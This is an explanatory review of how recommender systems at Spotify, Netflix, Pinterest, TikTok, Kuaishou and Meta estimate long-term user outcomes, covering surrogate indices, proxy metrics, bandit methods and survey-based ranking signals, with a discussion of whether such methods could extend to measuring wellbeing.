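A newly released show has no 60-day outcomes to learn from yet. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by learning from partial feedback as it arrives.

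The score also depends on how often a show publishes. Someone who half-listens to a daily news podcast every morning could add 60 to the reward, one for the first day and one for each of the next 59. Someone who plays a nine-part running course at one part a day, finishes it and takes up running would add at most 9.

### One recommendation, followed for 60 days

The first live test used a banner on Spotify's home screen that promotes a single show. Editors in each of 12 markets picked between 3 and 74 shows exclusive to Spotify. During one week, each user in the test received one recommendation of a show they had never played, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. In the control group, the system chose the show with the highest probability of an immediate play. In the main treatment group, it chose the show with the highest long-term score. For two other groups, the system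 used each show's average number of return days instead of a personalised prediction, and for one of these it gave the average less weight by taking its square root.

All four policies picked the same show for about 37% of users, partly because some markets had few candidates. Among the other 63%, fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term policy than under the control policy, but average minutes with the show over 60 days were 81% higher and the average number of active days was 32% higher. Median listening time was also more than 80% higher, so a few devoted fans can't explain the result.

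These figures imply that people listened for about 37% longer on each active day (1.81 / 1.32 ≈ 1.37), although the score counts only days. The shows the long-term policy favoured may have had longer episodes, or people may have finished more of them.

The test also checked the surrogacy assumption, and the predicted return days matched the observed ones almost perfectly. They might not have matched, because most of the training data came from people who had found the shows in other ways, and people who search for a show might be keener than people who tap on a banner.

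The results don't measure indirect effects, because they compare minutes spent on one show in the treatment group with minutes spent on another show in the control group. A control user who soon stopped listening to the recommended podcast may have spent the time on a different one.

### Nine weeks of a changed shelf

A second test measured total podcast listening. It used a row of recommendations called "Shows you might like", which Spotify pinned near the top of the home screen for nine weeks. One model selected about 100 candidates for each user from tens of thousands of shows, and the experiment changed only their order. Spotify ranked them by the probability of an immediate play for the control group, and by that probability multiplied by (1 + predicted return days) for the main treatment group. This comparison isolates the effect of the longer horizon, as the SlateQ test on YouTube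 did, and gives clear overall figures.

| Outcome | Change under long-term ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes with all podcasts in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Minutes with podcasts discovered in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

A lasting discovery was a new show that someone played on at least three days, for at least two hours in total, during those six weeks. All three measures included shows that users found anywhere in the app, so the gains weren't merely discoveries that moved from the search page to the home page. The difference in weekly listening took many weeks to develop fully, so an early measurement would have seriously underestimated it.

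The 1.7% is more informative than the 81%. It covers all podcast listening, most of which had nothing to do with this row of recommendations, and it is net of any old listening that new habits replaced. Maystre and colleagues take it as some assurance that the extra listening didn't come entirely at the expense of other podcasts.

Time spent on podcasts may come at the expense of something else. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Do podcast and music compete with one another?*, matched 270,000 Spotify users who had taken up podcasts with similar users who played only music. The new podcast listeners spent 1% less time on music, but their total streaming time rose by up to 20%. If podcasts caused this change, nearly all the time for them came from outside Spotify. However, the matching used only characteristics that Spotify records, such as age and past listening, so some people may have taken up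 podcasts because of a change it missed, such as a longer commute. In either case, Spotify's logs don't record whether the podcasts replaced silence on a train, sleep or a conversation.

### Evidence of indirect effects

An earlier experiment at Spotify gives some idea of what the method might miss. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each subscriber's home screen showed a row of ten podcasts to try. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen from each person's music listening, while the other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

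Personalisation raised podcast plays from the home screen by 55.75%. It also raised plays from the rest of the app by 10.47%, although the experiment changed nothing there. Some of this second increase presumably came from people returning to a recommended show through search or their library. The podcast method counts these returns because it includes listening anywhere in the app.

A change in what people looked for would be harder to accommodate. Among people who played podcasts, the variety of categories was 11.51% lower in the personalised group, and 3.31% lower even for plays that began outside the home screen. These comparisons aren't strictly causal, because personalisation also led more people to start playing podcasts, and the newcomers may have had narrower interests. However, Holtz and colleagues also found less variety when they estimated the effect on people who would have played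 a podcast in either group. They conclude that recommendations may influence people's preferences. If a true-crime recommendation makes someone less interested in science podcasts, the assumption of no indirect effects is false. The podcast score would not include that loss, because it is calculated separately for each show.

### Why the narrow outcome needs so much less data

Maystre and colleagues measured the statistical benefit of their assumptions by reanalysing the banner test. They treated the choice between the control policy and the long-term policy as a single action, and estimated its 60-day value in three ways:

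- **All podcasts:** average the minutes each person spent on every podcast.
- **Recommended show:** average the minutes each person spent on the recommended show.
- **Two stages:** multiply the share of people who played the recommended show by the average minutes in a separate sample of 7,000 discoveries.

The standard error of the all-podcasts estimate was more than 350 times that of the two-stage estimate. The data needed to detect a difference of a given size grows with the square of the standard error, so using total podcast listening would take over 120,000 times as much data. Even with 2.56 million users, the two policies couldn't be distinguished by total listening, although one policy led to 81% more listening to the recommended show among the users it affected.

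An invented example shows how narrowing the outcome reduces the data needed. Suppose total podcast listening over 60 days has a standard deviation of 1,500 minutes across users. 5% of users play a recommended show, and they spend an average of 100 minutes on it, with a standard deviation of 200. Across all users, including the 95% who don't play it, time spent on the show has a standard deviation of about 50 minutes. Measuring time on the show instead of total listening therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 900. The two-stage method records only whether each person pressed play and counts every play as 100 minutes, which lowers the standard deviation to about 22 minutes and cuts the data needed by another factor of five.

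The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it counts only the new randomised recommendations and leaves out the 7,000 discoveries the method also uses. Spotify would have records of such discoveries anyway, but it had not kept the original ones, so the researchers reused part of the test data instead.

A more serious limitation is that the three estimates measure the same difference only if the assumptions are true. If people made time for the recommended show by dropping other podcasts, the two-stage estimate would be very precise but too high, and collecting more data wouldn't reveal the error. The nine-week test is therefore valuable because it could detect a change in total podcast listening. Its new ranking applied every time a person opened the home screen, whereas the banner test changed only one recommendation per person.

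### Dividing credit among recommendations

The full formula credits a recommendation only for the change it makes. This matters most for familiar shows, which people often play without prompting. Suppose Nadia listens to a news podcast almost every day. She has a 90% chance of playing it today if the app recommends it and an 85% chance if it doesn't. Playing it today would raise her expected return days only from 40 to 40.5, so the recommendation's value is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. She has also mostly stopped listening to a science podcast. A recommendation would raise her chance of playing it from 2% to 12%, and a play would raise her expected return days from 3 to 8, so its value is 0.10 × 6 = 0.60. The app should therefore recommend the science podcast, even though she is far less likely to play it.

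An analysis of logs for three podcasts found a similar pattern. Recommendations often had the largest predicted effects on people who had listened little recently, and the best show to recommend depended on a person's history with each one. These estimates are correlational, and Maystre and colleagues did not test the method live for familiar shows. Using it for those shows requires a record of each user's listening in almost real time, and Spotify gave priority to new shows, where the potential gain was larger and the engineering simpler.

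The same rule divides credit between a first recommendation and later reminders by giving each one the change in expected future listening at the moment it appears. Maystre and colleagues consider a new policy that replaces a fraction β of the old policy's choices in one part of the app. They prove that if the Q-values are accurate and β is small, the sum of the credits equals the total change in long-term value, apart from an error proportional to β². At β = 1%, the change is proportional to 0.01 and the error to 0.0001. For a complete redesign, the error could be as large as the change.

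### Coordinating separate teams

The two-part score also suits a company where different teams run different parts of the app. At Spotify, each team keeps its own model of immediate responses, for example to banners or search results. A central team maintains the models of return days, which the other teams combine with their own predictions. This lets them all work towards the same long-term outcome without planning every change together.

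In mathematical terms, this is coordinate ascent, which improves one part of a system while the others stay fixed. Maystre and colleagues describe it as decentralised, not coordinated, and it can miss improvements that require two teams to act at once. Suppose long courses would do well if the home page introduced them and the search page later reminded people to continue. The home-page team correctly estimates no benefit from introducing courses that people forget, and the search team correctly estimates none from reminders about courses that nobody has started, so neither team makes the change.

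Similar problems can arise between two stages of one recommender. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai et al., 2026) describes GLIDE, a language model with about a billion parameters that proposes podcast episodes. It learns to predict what a user will play next among shows they have listened to for less than ten minutes in the past 28 days. In a 21-day test, adding its proposals to the existing ones raised plays of such shows by 5.4% per user and plays of entirely new shows by 14.3%. A separate model ranks the proposals, so a long-term score could determine their order. But that model can only rank shows that an earlier model has proposed, and GLIDE is trained to predict the next play. The paper leaves better evaluation of long-term recommendations to future work.

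### Whether the method could extend to wellbeing

Return days are more informative than a first play, but they still measure use. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022) describes a live comparison of two podcast recommenders, one optimised for plays and the other for subscriptions. It reports that people's listening differed substantially between the two, and that optimising for plays can undermine their aspirational interests. Counting plays for 60 days doesn't necessarily solve this, because a listener might subscribe to a running course to become a runner and still play the news every morning out of habit.

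The decomposition would fail if Spotify used the score from a wellbeing questionnaire on day 60 as the reward instead of return days. It requires a reward that is a sum over shows, and no part of a questionnaire score can be attributed to any one show.

The old listening records would also be much less useful for estimating effects on wellbeing. Someone who never discovers a show almost never listens to it, so the researchers could treat nearly all the return days after a discovery as its effect. But Nadia will have a wellbeing score on day 60 whether or not she discovers the running podcast. If its listeners score higher than average, they may already have been healthier, and a regression on past discoveries could mistake this for a benefit of the show.

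Measuring the benefit properly would take an experiment for each show or type of show. If the recommendation persuaded 6% of recipients to try the running podcast, and trying it raised those people's wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the average effect across all recipients would be 0.003 SD. Detecting that effect would take about 3.5 million completed questionnaires, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests.

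Indirect effects would be a problem even with that much data, because they are probably how a podcast affects wellbeing. The running podcast might help Nadia by getting her out of the house, or harm her by keeping her up late or replacing a weekly call with a friend. None of these is a change in how often she plays the podcast, and most happen outside the app. Ignoring indirect effects removed much of the noise and probably a modest part of the signal when the outcome was listening, but it could also remove most of the signal when the outcome is wellbeing.

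A service could keep the method's precision by choosing a narrow outcome that people say they want, such as finishing a course they meant to complete. Finishing is tied to a single show and almost never happens unless the user discovers that show, so the same formula would work with the probability of finishing in place of return days. The service still wouldn't know whether finishing more courses makes people better off. It could test this by ranking shows this way for a randomly chosen half of its users and surveying both halves 60 days later.

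## Evidence from logs and past experiments: early signals in place of late outcomes

Spotify's podcast method uses a surrogate that covers one show at a time. Economists have developed a more general version that combines many early measurements into a single forecast of a late outcome. Several platforms have checked such forecasts against old A/B tests that ran long enough to measure the late outcome.

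### Two incomplete data sets

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, consider a researcher with two data sets, neither of which is enough alone. The experimental data set records each person's treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the late outcome. The observational data set records the early measurements and the late outcome, but not the treatment. Both include characteristics that predate the treatment, such as age. For Nadia's video app, the experimental data could come from a two-week A/B test of a new ranking, and the observational data from users who answered a wellbeing questionnaire on day 60 after the app had logged their first two weeks.

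The surrogate index is the average late outcome Y, in the observational data, of people with given early measurements s and characteristics x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researcher calculates this forecast for everyone in the experiment, then estimates the effect by subtracting the control group's average forecast from the treated group's. If the relationship is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose a new ranking adds 0.5 saves a week and removes 0.2 late-night sessions. In the questionnaire data, each weekly save is associated with 0.01 SD higher wellbeing, and each late-night session with 0.04 SD lower wellbeing. The estimated effect is then 0.005 + 0.008 = 0.013 SD.

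The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same characteristics, chance decides who gets the treatment. A feed meets this condition by assigning users at random.
- **Surrogacy:** once the researcher knows someone's early measurements and characteristics, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome. Two similar people who watched, saved and skipped the same things for two weeks must have the same expected wellbeing on day 60, whichever ranking they had.
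- **Comparability:** the same early measurements predict the same late outcome in both data sets. People who answer questionnaires must therefore resemble the people in the test, and the relationship must survive changes in the season and the app.

The surrogacy assumption is hard to defend when a ranking change is permanent, because the change goes on affecting people after the early measurements end. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The comparability assumption is doubtful too, because short tests include too many highly active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app while they run.

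The two data sets can't show whether surrogacy fails, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They hid the later outcomes at one site and the treatment assignments at three others. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to recover the nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such checks. However, employment at 18 months is itself an early measure of long-term employment, and click logs contain no comparable measure of wellbeing.

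### How a sound correlation can give the wrong sign

Suppose that in the app's past data, each extra minute of daily viewing was associated with wellbeing 0.005 SD higher, because people enjoyed what they watched. A new ranking adds four minutes a day, so the index predicts a gain of 0.02 SD. But the new minutes come late at night, whereas earlier increases came mostly in the daytime. The lost sleep, which viewing time doesn't capture, lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD, so the true effect is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 SD. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

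The wrong answer would also look very precise. If daily viewing has a standard deviation of 20 minutes across users, the forecast's standard deviation is only 0.1 SD of wellbeing. The sample-size formula for A/B tests then gives about 800 people to detect the predicted gain, but about 35,000 completed questionnaires to detect the real loss. Experts at the workshop had seen the same problem with business outcomes. Confidence intervals from an index are often much narrower than those from the long-run metric, but they don't account for the possibility that the index is wrong.

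Adding late-night viewing to the index would fix this example, and Athey and colleagues combine many early measurements for the same reason. The fix works only if someone thinks of sleep beforehand and the old data include enough people whose nighttime habits changed.

Extra measurements may not solve a second problem, confounding, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes from effects that bypass the surrogate. Chen (2026) gives an example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*. Let T be 1 under the new ranking and 0 under the old one, and let U be an unrecorded factor such as free time. Viewing is S = T + U and the late outcome is Y = S + U, so the ranking affects Y only through S. In data from the old ranking, T = 0, so S = U and Y = 2S. The index therefore predicts that raising S by 1 will raise Y by 2,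 but the true effect is 1.

With a small change to the equations, the index predicts an effect with the wrong sign. Suppose viewing is harmful and free time is good for people, so that Y = −S + 2U. The old data then show Y = S, and the index predicts a gain of 1 from a ranking that causes a loss of 1.

A service that waits for some of the late outcomes can compare them with the forecast, but Chen found that this check often misses serious errors. One test used early signals in place of purchases in an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The forecast was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. The check detected this error in only 11% of random splits of the data. It did detect the problem in an experiment with 14 million users.

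Chen recommends a method called PPI++, which relies on the people whose outcomes are known and uses forecasts only to reduce noise:

Effect = effect among people with known outcomes + λ × (forecast effect among everyone − forecast effect among people with known outcomes)

The number λ sets how much weight the forecasts get. Poor forecasts reduce the gain in precision without biasing the estimate, as long as the known outcomes are numerous and come from a random sample. People who answer wellbeing questionnaires aren't a random sample, and the gain would probably be small anyway. If logged behaviour explained 1% of the variance in wellbeing and a fifth of users answered, the forecasts would cut the variance of the estimate by at most 0.8%.

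### Two weeks against nine at Netflix

Early signals do much better when the late outcome is more of the same behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, went back to completed tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 new variants. The outcome was a daily measure of what members did, averaged over 63 days. A linear model forecast it from the first 14 days:

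Forecast = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the measure on day 1, Y₂ on day 2, and so on. The researchers fitted the coefficients either to the same members' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test, and the results were much the same. They then compared the conclusions a team would have reached from the forecast with those it would have reached after 63 days.

The forecast and the direct 63-day results agreed for about 95% of variants, counting each result as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. Calling every variant non-significant would have matched the direct results about 79% of the time. The published figures also don't quite fit together. The paper reports that about 86.5% of the forecast results weren't significant, and that 7.5-point gap from the direct results would limit agreement to 92.5%.

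For every 100 variants that a team would have launched based on 63-day results, the forecast would have led it to launch 65 of them, plus about 17 others whose 63-day results weren't significantly positive. The team would never have launched a variant with a significantly negative 63-day result. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more tests would make up for the missed launches, and that cutting tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. They assume that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that the gains from separate launches add up.

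Part of this success comes from the definition of the outcome. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so a chance rise in those days raises both the forecast and the result. The forecast also uses the same measure as the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues call such a forecast an autosurrogate and report broad agreement at the workshop that it is hard to beat. A short A/B test of a feed provides an autosurrogate for wellbeing only if the service sends users an early wellbeing questionnaire.

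Checks at other companies have had similar results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index with actual revenue from subscribers over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimate of the average effect was indistinguishable from the true one. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a newer project at Netflix, in which researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have improved the company's main long-term metric. Netflix then adopted a new proxy, a weighted combination of several short-term metrics, and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of writing.

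### Where early and late effects diverge

Most of the workshop's participants didn't consider reversals of sign a common problem. Microsoft, for example, couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected include several changes to the quality of content:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
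| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking for one group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |

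A service that wanted to improve wellbeing would presumably make changes of this kind, so the low overall rate of reversals may be misleading for it. Even the later effects in the table are measures of use, not wellbeing.

The archive of past experiments may be unrepresentative. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, especially harmful ones, so long-running tests contain few examples of serious damage. A proxy's correlation with the long-term outcome can also break down once the proxy becomes a target. One participant gave the example of a team that notices a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 without creating the habit that used to cause it.

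### Noise that makes proxies look good

With an archive, researchers can ask a different question from the one that Athey and colleagues posed. Instead of assuming surrogacy, they can look at whether the tests that moved a proxy most also moved the long-term metric most. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommender, each with roughly a million to a hundred million users. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term metric:

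Quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Here r is the correlation across tests between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. A proxy can score badly either because it isn't closely related to the outcome or because effects on it are hard to measure.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, and small tests should use a less noisy proxy while large tests should use one closer to the real goal. In an invented example, proxy A has r = 0.8, and its noise variance in a test of a million people is 15 times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.8 / √16 = 0.20. Proxy B has r = 0.3 but a ratio of only 0.25, so its quality is 0.27. With 15 million people, the noise variance falls by a factor of 15, which raises A's quality to 0.57 but B's to only 0.30.

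Estimating r is difficult because the proxy and the long-term metric come from the same people. If chance puts unusually keen users in the treatment group, both will rise even when the treatment does nothing. For many proxies in the archive, noise in the proxy had a correlation of about 0.6 with noise in the long-term metric. In the researchers' simulation, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53, so a weak proxy looks like a fairly good one. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by reshuffling the treatment labels at random. This removes any real effects, yet a strong relationship between the two metrics usually remains. One remedy is to split each test's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

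Tripuraneni and colleagues used a statistical model to separate true effects from noise, then made a weighted combination of three proxies that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They evaluated the combination on tests they hadn't used for fitting. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. The proxy score rises when a proxy agrees with significant changes in the long-term metric and falls when the signs are opposite.

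| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New combination, weighted by test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier method's combination | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First proxy alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second proxy alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Third proxy alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The combined proxy had higher quality than its components, but 0.302 is still low. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as the paper's model assumes, a proxy of that quality has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those tests have effects close to zero, where a wrong sign matters little. Even so, this result is much weaker than one might expect from Netflix's record on launches.

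### Revising a forecast as the days arrive

A fixed two-week index leaves out everything that happens after day 14. It also doesn't help with newly released podcasts, for which Spotify's system used the same default number of return days for every listener. Zhang and colleagues at Spotify designed Impatient Bandits for these shows.

The method represents each show by 60 unknown numbers, one for its new listeners' average engagement on each day after they discover it. It bases its initial probability distribution for these numbers on older shows, using their typical values, how much they vary between shows, and how strongly early engagement correlates with later engagement. A Bayesian filter, which updates probabilities as data come in, then revises the estimates of all 60 numbers every day, including those for days that no listener has reached.

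Suppose that, for a typical older show, 20% of new listeners come back on day 7, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between shows. Listeners return on 6 days in total, with a standard deviation of 2, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.8. A new show has 400 listeners who have reached day 7, and 30% of them came back that day, 10 points more than expected. With 400 people, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the filter treats 5² / (5² + 2²) = 86% of the surprise as real. The forecast becomes

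6 + 0.8 × (2/5) × 0.86 × 10 ≈ 8.8 return days

and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.3. Spotify would have this estimate 53 days before the first complete outcome.

The researchers call the information gained in this way the value of progressive feedback. It equals half the natural logarithm of a ratio: the variance of the belief about a show's average reward when only complete outcomes count, divided by the variance when partial ones count too. In the example this is ½ ln(4 / 1.79) ≈ 0.40. For an algorithm that chooses shows by drawing at random from its current beliefs and recommending the best draw, they prove that

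Expected loss on day t ≤ e^(−value) × (bound when waiting for complete outcomes)

apart from a small rounding term. The loss is measured against always recommending the best show. A value of 0.40 lowers the bound by a third. If early days reveal nothing, the value is zero and the algorithm might as well wait. If they reveal everything, it learns as though there were no delay.

In simulations with listening records for 200 shows, the algorithm did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that used only whether listeners came back the next day kept making serious mistakes. The first algorithm's advantage over waiting 60 days largely disappeared when the researchers replaced its starting belief with an uninformative one. An algorithm for wellbeing would need a similar starting belief, based on the measured effects of many earlier items on wellbeing.

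The live test covered hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group had Spotify's existing long-term ranking of "Shows you might like", and the treatment group had the same ranking with the filter's estimates of return days. For recently released shows, the treatment group made nearly 30% more discoveries per impression (one appearance of a recommendation on a screen). Their listening minutes, active days and return days per impression over the following 60 days were all more than 50% higher. The new ranking showed recent releases about as often as the old one but chose different ones. Across the whole shelf, active days per impression were 7% higher, and minutes and return days were over 10% higher, although people made slightly fewer discoveries.

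The test measures the benefit of the filter rather than the full algorithm, because the live version always ranked by the average forecast and never explored on purpose. It also counts only listening that followed directly from a recommendation, so unlike the earlier nine-week test, it doesn't show whether people listened more overall.

### Pinterest's search for signs of return

Spotify could use early days of listening as a signal because its reward was more days of listening. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched a wider range of behaviour on Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins, for signs that users would keep returning.

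The researchers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. For each person they picked one day, the pivot day, and checked whether the person was active on at least three days in each of the two weeks that followed. About 4% were. From 174 basic measures of behaviour on the pivot day, the researchers built about 1,000 candidate signals. They kept those that correlated with later return, were visible within or soon after a session, and still helped predict return when combined with the others. The random forest used for screening had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 on new data, which is useful for ranking candidates but far from reliable for any one person.

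Several signals changed sign depending on how the researchers adjusted for exposure. One method compared a person's activity with their own past levels. The other made the same comparison after dividing activity by the number of pins the person had seen. Clicking pins and lightly sampling many categories were positive signals under the first method and negative under the second. For example, someone who usually clicks 5 of the 50 pins they see might click 18 of 300 on the pivot day, so their clicks more than triple while their click rate falls from 10% to 6%. Saves, deep engagement with varied content, and following a chain of related pins stayed positive under both methods.

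Dividing by exposure removes one distortion but may add another, because good recommendations may be the reason someone keeps scrolling. If so, the extra pins they see are partly a benefit of those recommendations, but the adjustment counts them against the signals. The researchers also found that deeper actions preceded longer sessions, and that people came back sooner after longer sessions, by about 2.2 hours when the threshold for a longer session was five minutes. They acknowledge that these links are observational. People with a free weekend or a kitchen to redecorate may save more pins, stay longer and come back sooner whatever Pinterest shows them.

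The researchers turned the screening results into three rewards:

- **Deeper sessions:** a discounted sum of valuable actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, later in the same session.
- **Shallow views:** a penalty for opening a pin and leaving it almost at once, with no valuable action afterwards.
- **New interests:** extra weight in training for pins that a person engaged with and that differed from all their established interests.

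Ranking models learn to predict the first two the same way they learn to predict clicks, without reinforcement learning. The system labels each recommendation with what the user did later that day. Users' return over the following weeks helped select the rewards but isn't part of them, so the learning signal covers at most a day after the recommendation.

Live tests on Pinterest's home feed ran for three to four weeks, with 1.5% of traffic each. The reward for deeper sessions raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. The reward for new interests raised successful sessions by 0.10% and total time by 0.15%. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action, such as a save, a search or a click, so the measure overlaps with what the rewards encourage. Weekly active users, a more independent measure, rose by 0.1% in the tests of the reward for deeper sessions.

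The first version of the penalty for shallow views applied to any view shorter than one second. It passed offline screening, and the home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement in a live experiment showed engagement and retention declining among less active users. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. The researchers found in the logs that less active users' views became meaningful at about half a second, so they lowered the threshold for this group and adjusted the penalty's weight. In a month-long test, the new version raised successful sessions by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, with positive trends in active users for both groups.

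### An archive for wellbeing

That experiment could expose it because Pinterest logs who comes back. The platforms in these studies validated their surrogates against retention, consumption or revenue, so none of the results shows that a surrogate predicts effects on wellbeing. Even a plausible surrogate for wellbeing, such as the amount of toxic content in a feed, can fail and needs testing.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, a service needs at least some long-run experiments to validate an index, and learning one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Learning an index of ten signals this way would therefore take at least ten trials that measured wellbeing weeks later.

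Noise increases the number of trials needed. Suppose the true effects of ranking changes on wellbeing have a standard deviation of 0.03 SD, and a proxy's effects have a correlation of 0.5 with them. A trial with 8,700 completed questionnaires measures each wellbeing effect with a standard error of 0.021 SD, which lowers the observed correlation to about 0.41. Detecting that correlation with 80% probability would take about 45 such trials, or 390,000 questionnaires, even if logs measured the proxy perfectly. The result would apply only to similar changes. Workshop participants warned that an index built from notification experiments can be very misleading for ranking experiments, and that indices go out of date as the experiments change.

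## Survey evidence: what users report, and whether it can serve as a reward

Platforms already survey their users every day, but nearly always about a single post or video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such surveys, though those companies may be unusual. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, describes surveys as far from widespread in ranking, because the answers are noisy and people get annoyed when they are asked often.

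### From a few answers to a score for every video

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses survey answers to help rank videos. Some users see a question in their feed about a video they recently watched. One version asks whether they liked it, and another asks whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A neural network trained on the answers estimates how likely any user is to give each answer about any video. TikTok multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the ranking score, alongside the usual predictions of likes and follows.

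Survey answers are extremely sparse. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of these, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. At that rate, Nadia would see about 15 questionnaires across her 3,000 recommendations and would most likely answer none.

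Kuaishou trains a small add-on network on survey answers alone, because clicks would outweigh the answers if a single network learned from both. The main network can use the add-on's output, but training on clicks can't alter the add-on. Another term in the training objective nudges the main ranking to put videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

Meta has tried asking users how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries. A simple model predicts the answer for all other videos. The system raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, lowers it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

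| Change tested | Length | Users' reports | Return visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuaishou's add-on, two feeds | 7 days | "Satisfied" answers up 0.93% and 0.53% | LT7 up 0.042% and 0.043% |
| Meta's intent-to-return score | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.030% (± 0.026) |
| Better network for TikTok's survey model | Long-term, length not given | "Inappropriate" answers down 0.58% | Retention up 0.01% |

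The gains in return visits are tiny, and Meta's is barely distinguishable from zero. At the workshop, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The published tests now provide some, mostly over one or two weeks. They also show that companies judge a survey term by whether it reduces complaints and brings people back, which makes it another surrogate for retention. None of the three tests measured wellbeing.

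### What a predicted answer leaves out

One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variance. Such weak predictions can still be useful because a feed chooses from many candidates. The highest prediction among 1,700 would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations (SD) above average, and the person's answer would then be 0.2 × 3.4 ≈ 0.7 SD better than for a random candidate.

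This calculation assumes that the correlation holds when the system compares videos for one person. Part of the correlation may come from some people being easier to please than others, which doesn't help the system choose a video for Nadia. TikTok couldn't check this directly, because too few people answer surveys about more than one video. Yu and colleagues instead tested whether the predictions matched each user's likes, shares, dislikes and reports. Kuaishou validated its questionnaire similarly, by showing that people who answered "satisfied" also engaged more with the video. Such checks can catch a broken survey, but they favour surveys that agree with behaviour, even though platforms introduced surveys to learn what behaviour doesn't reveal.

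The Meta experiment illustrates the loss. Adding a person's actual answer to a model of next-day return raised its AUC from 0.83 to 0.86, and from 0.63 to 0.70 for people with little recorded activity. Answers to two other questions, about whether a video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time, did not significantly improve the model. But for nearly every view, the live ranking has no actual answer, so it uses a prediction calculated from information the platform already had: engagement forecasts, past behaviour and facts about the video. Training on survey answers can change how the system weighs this information, but the system still can't learn what Nadia thought of a video if nobody asked her.

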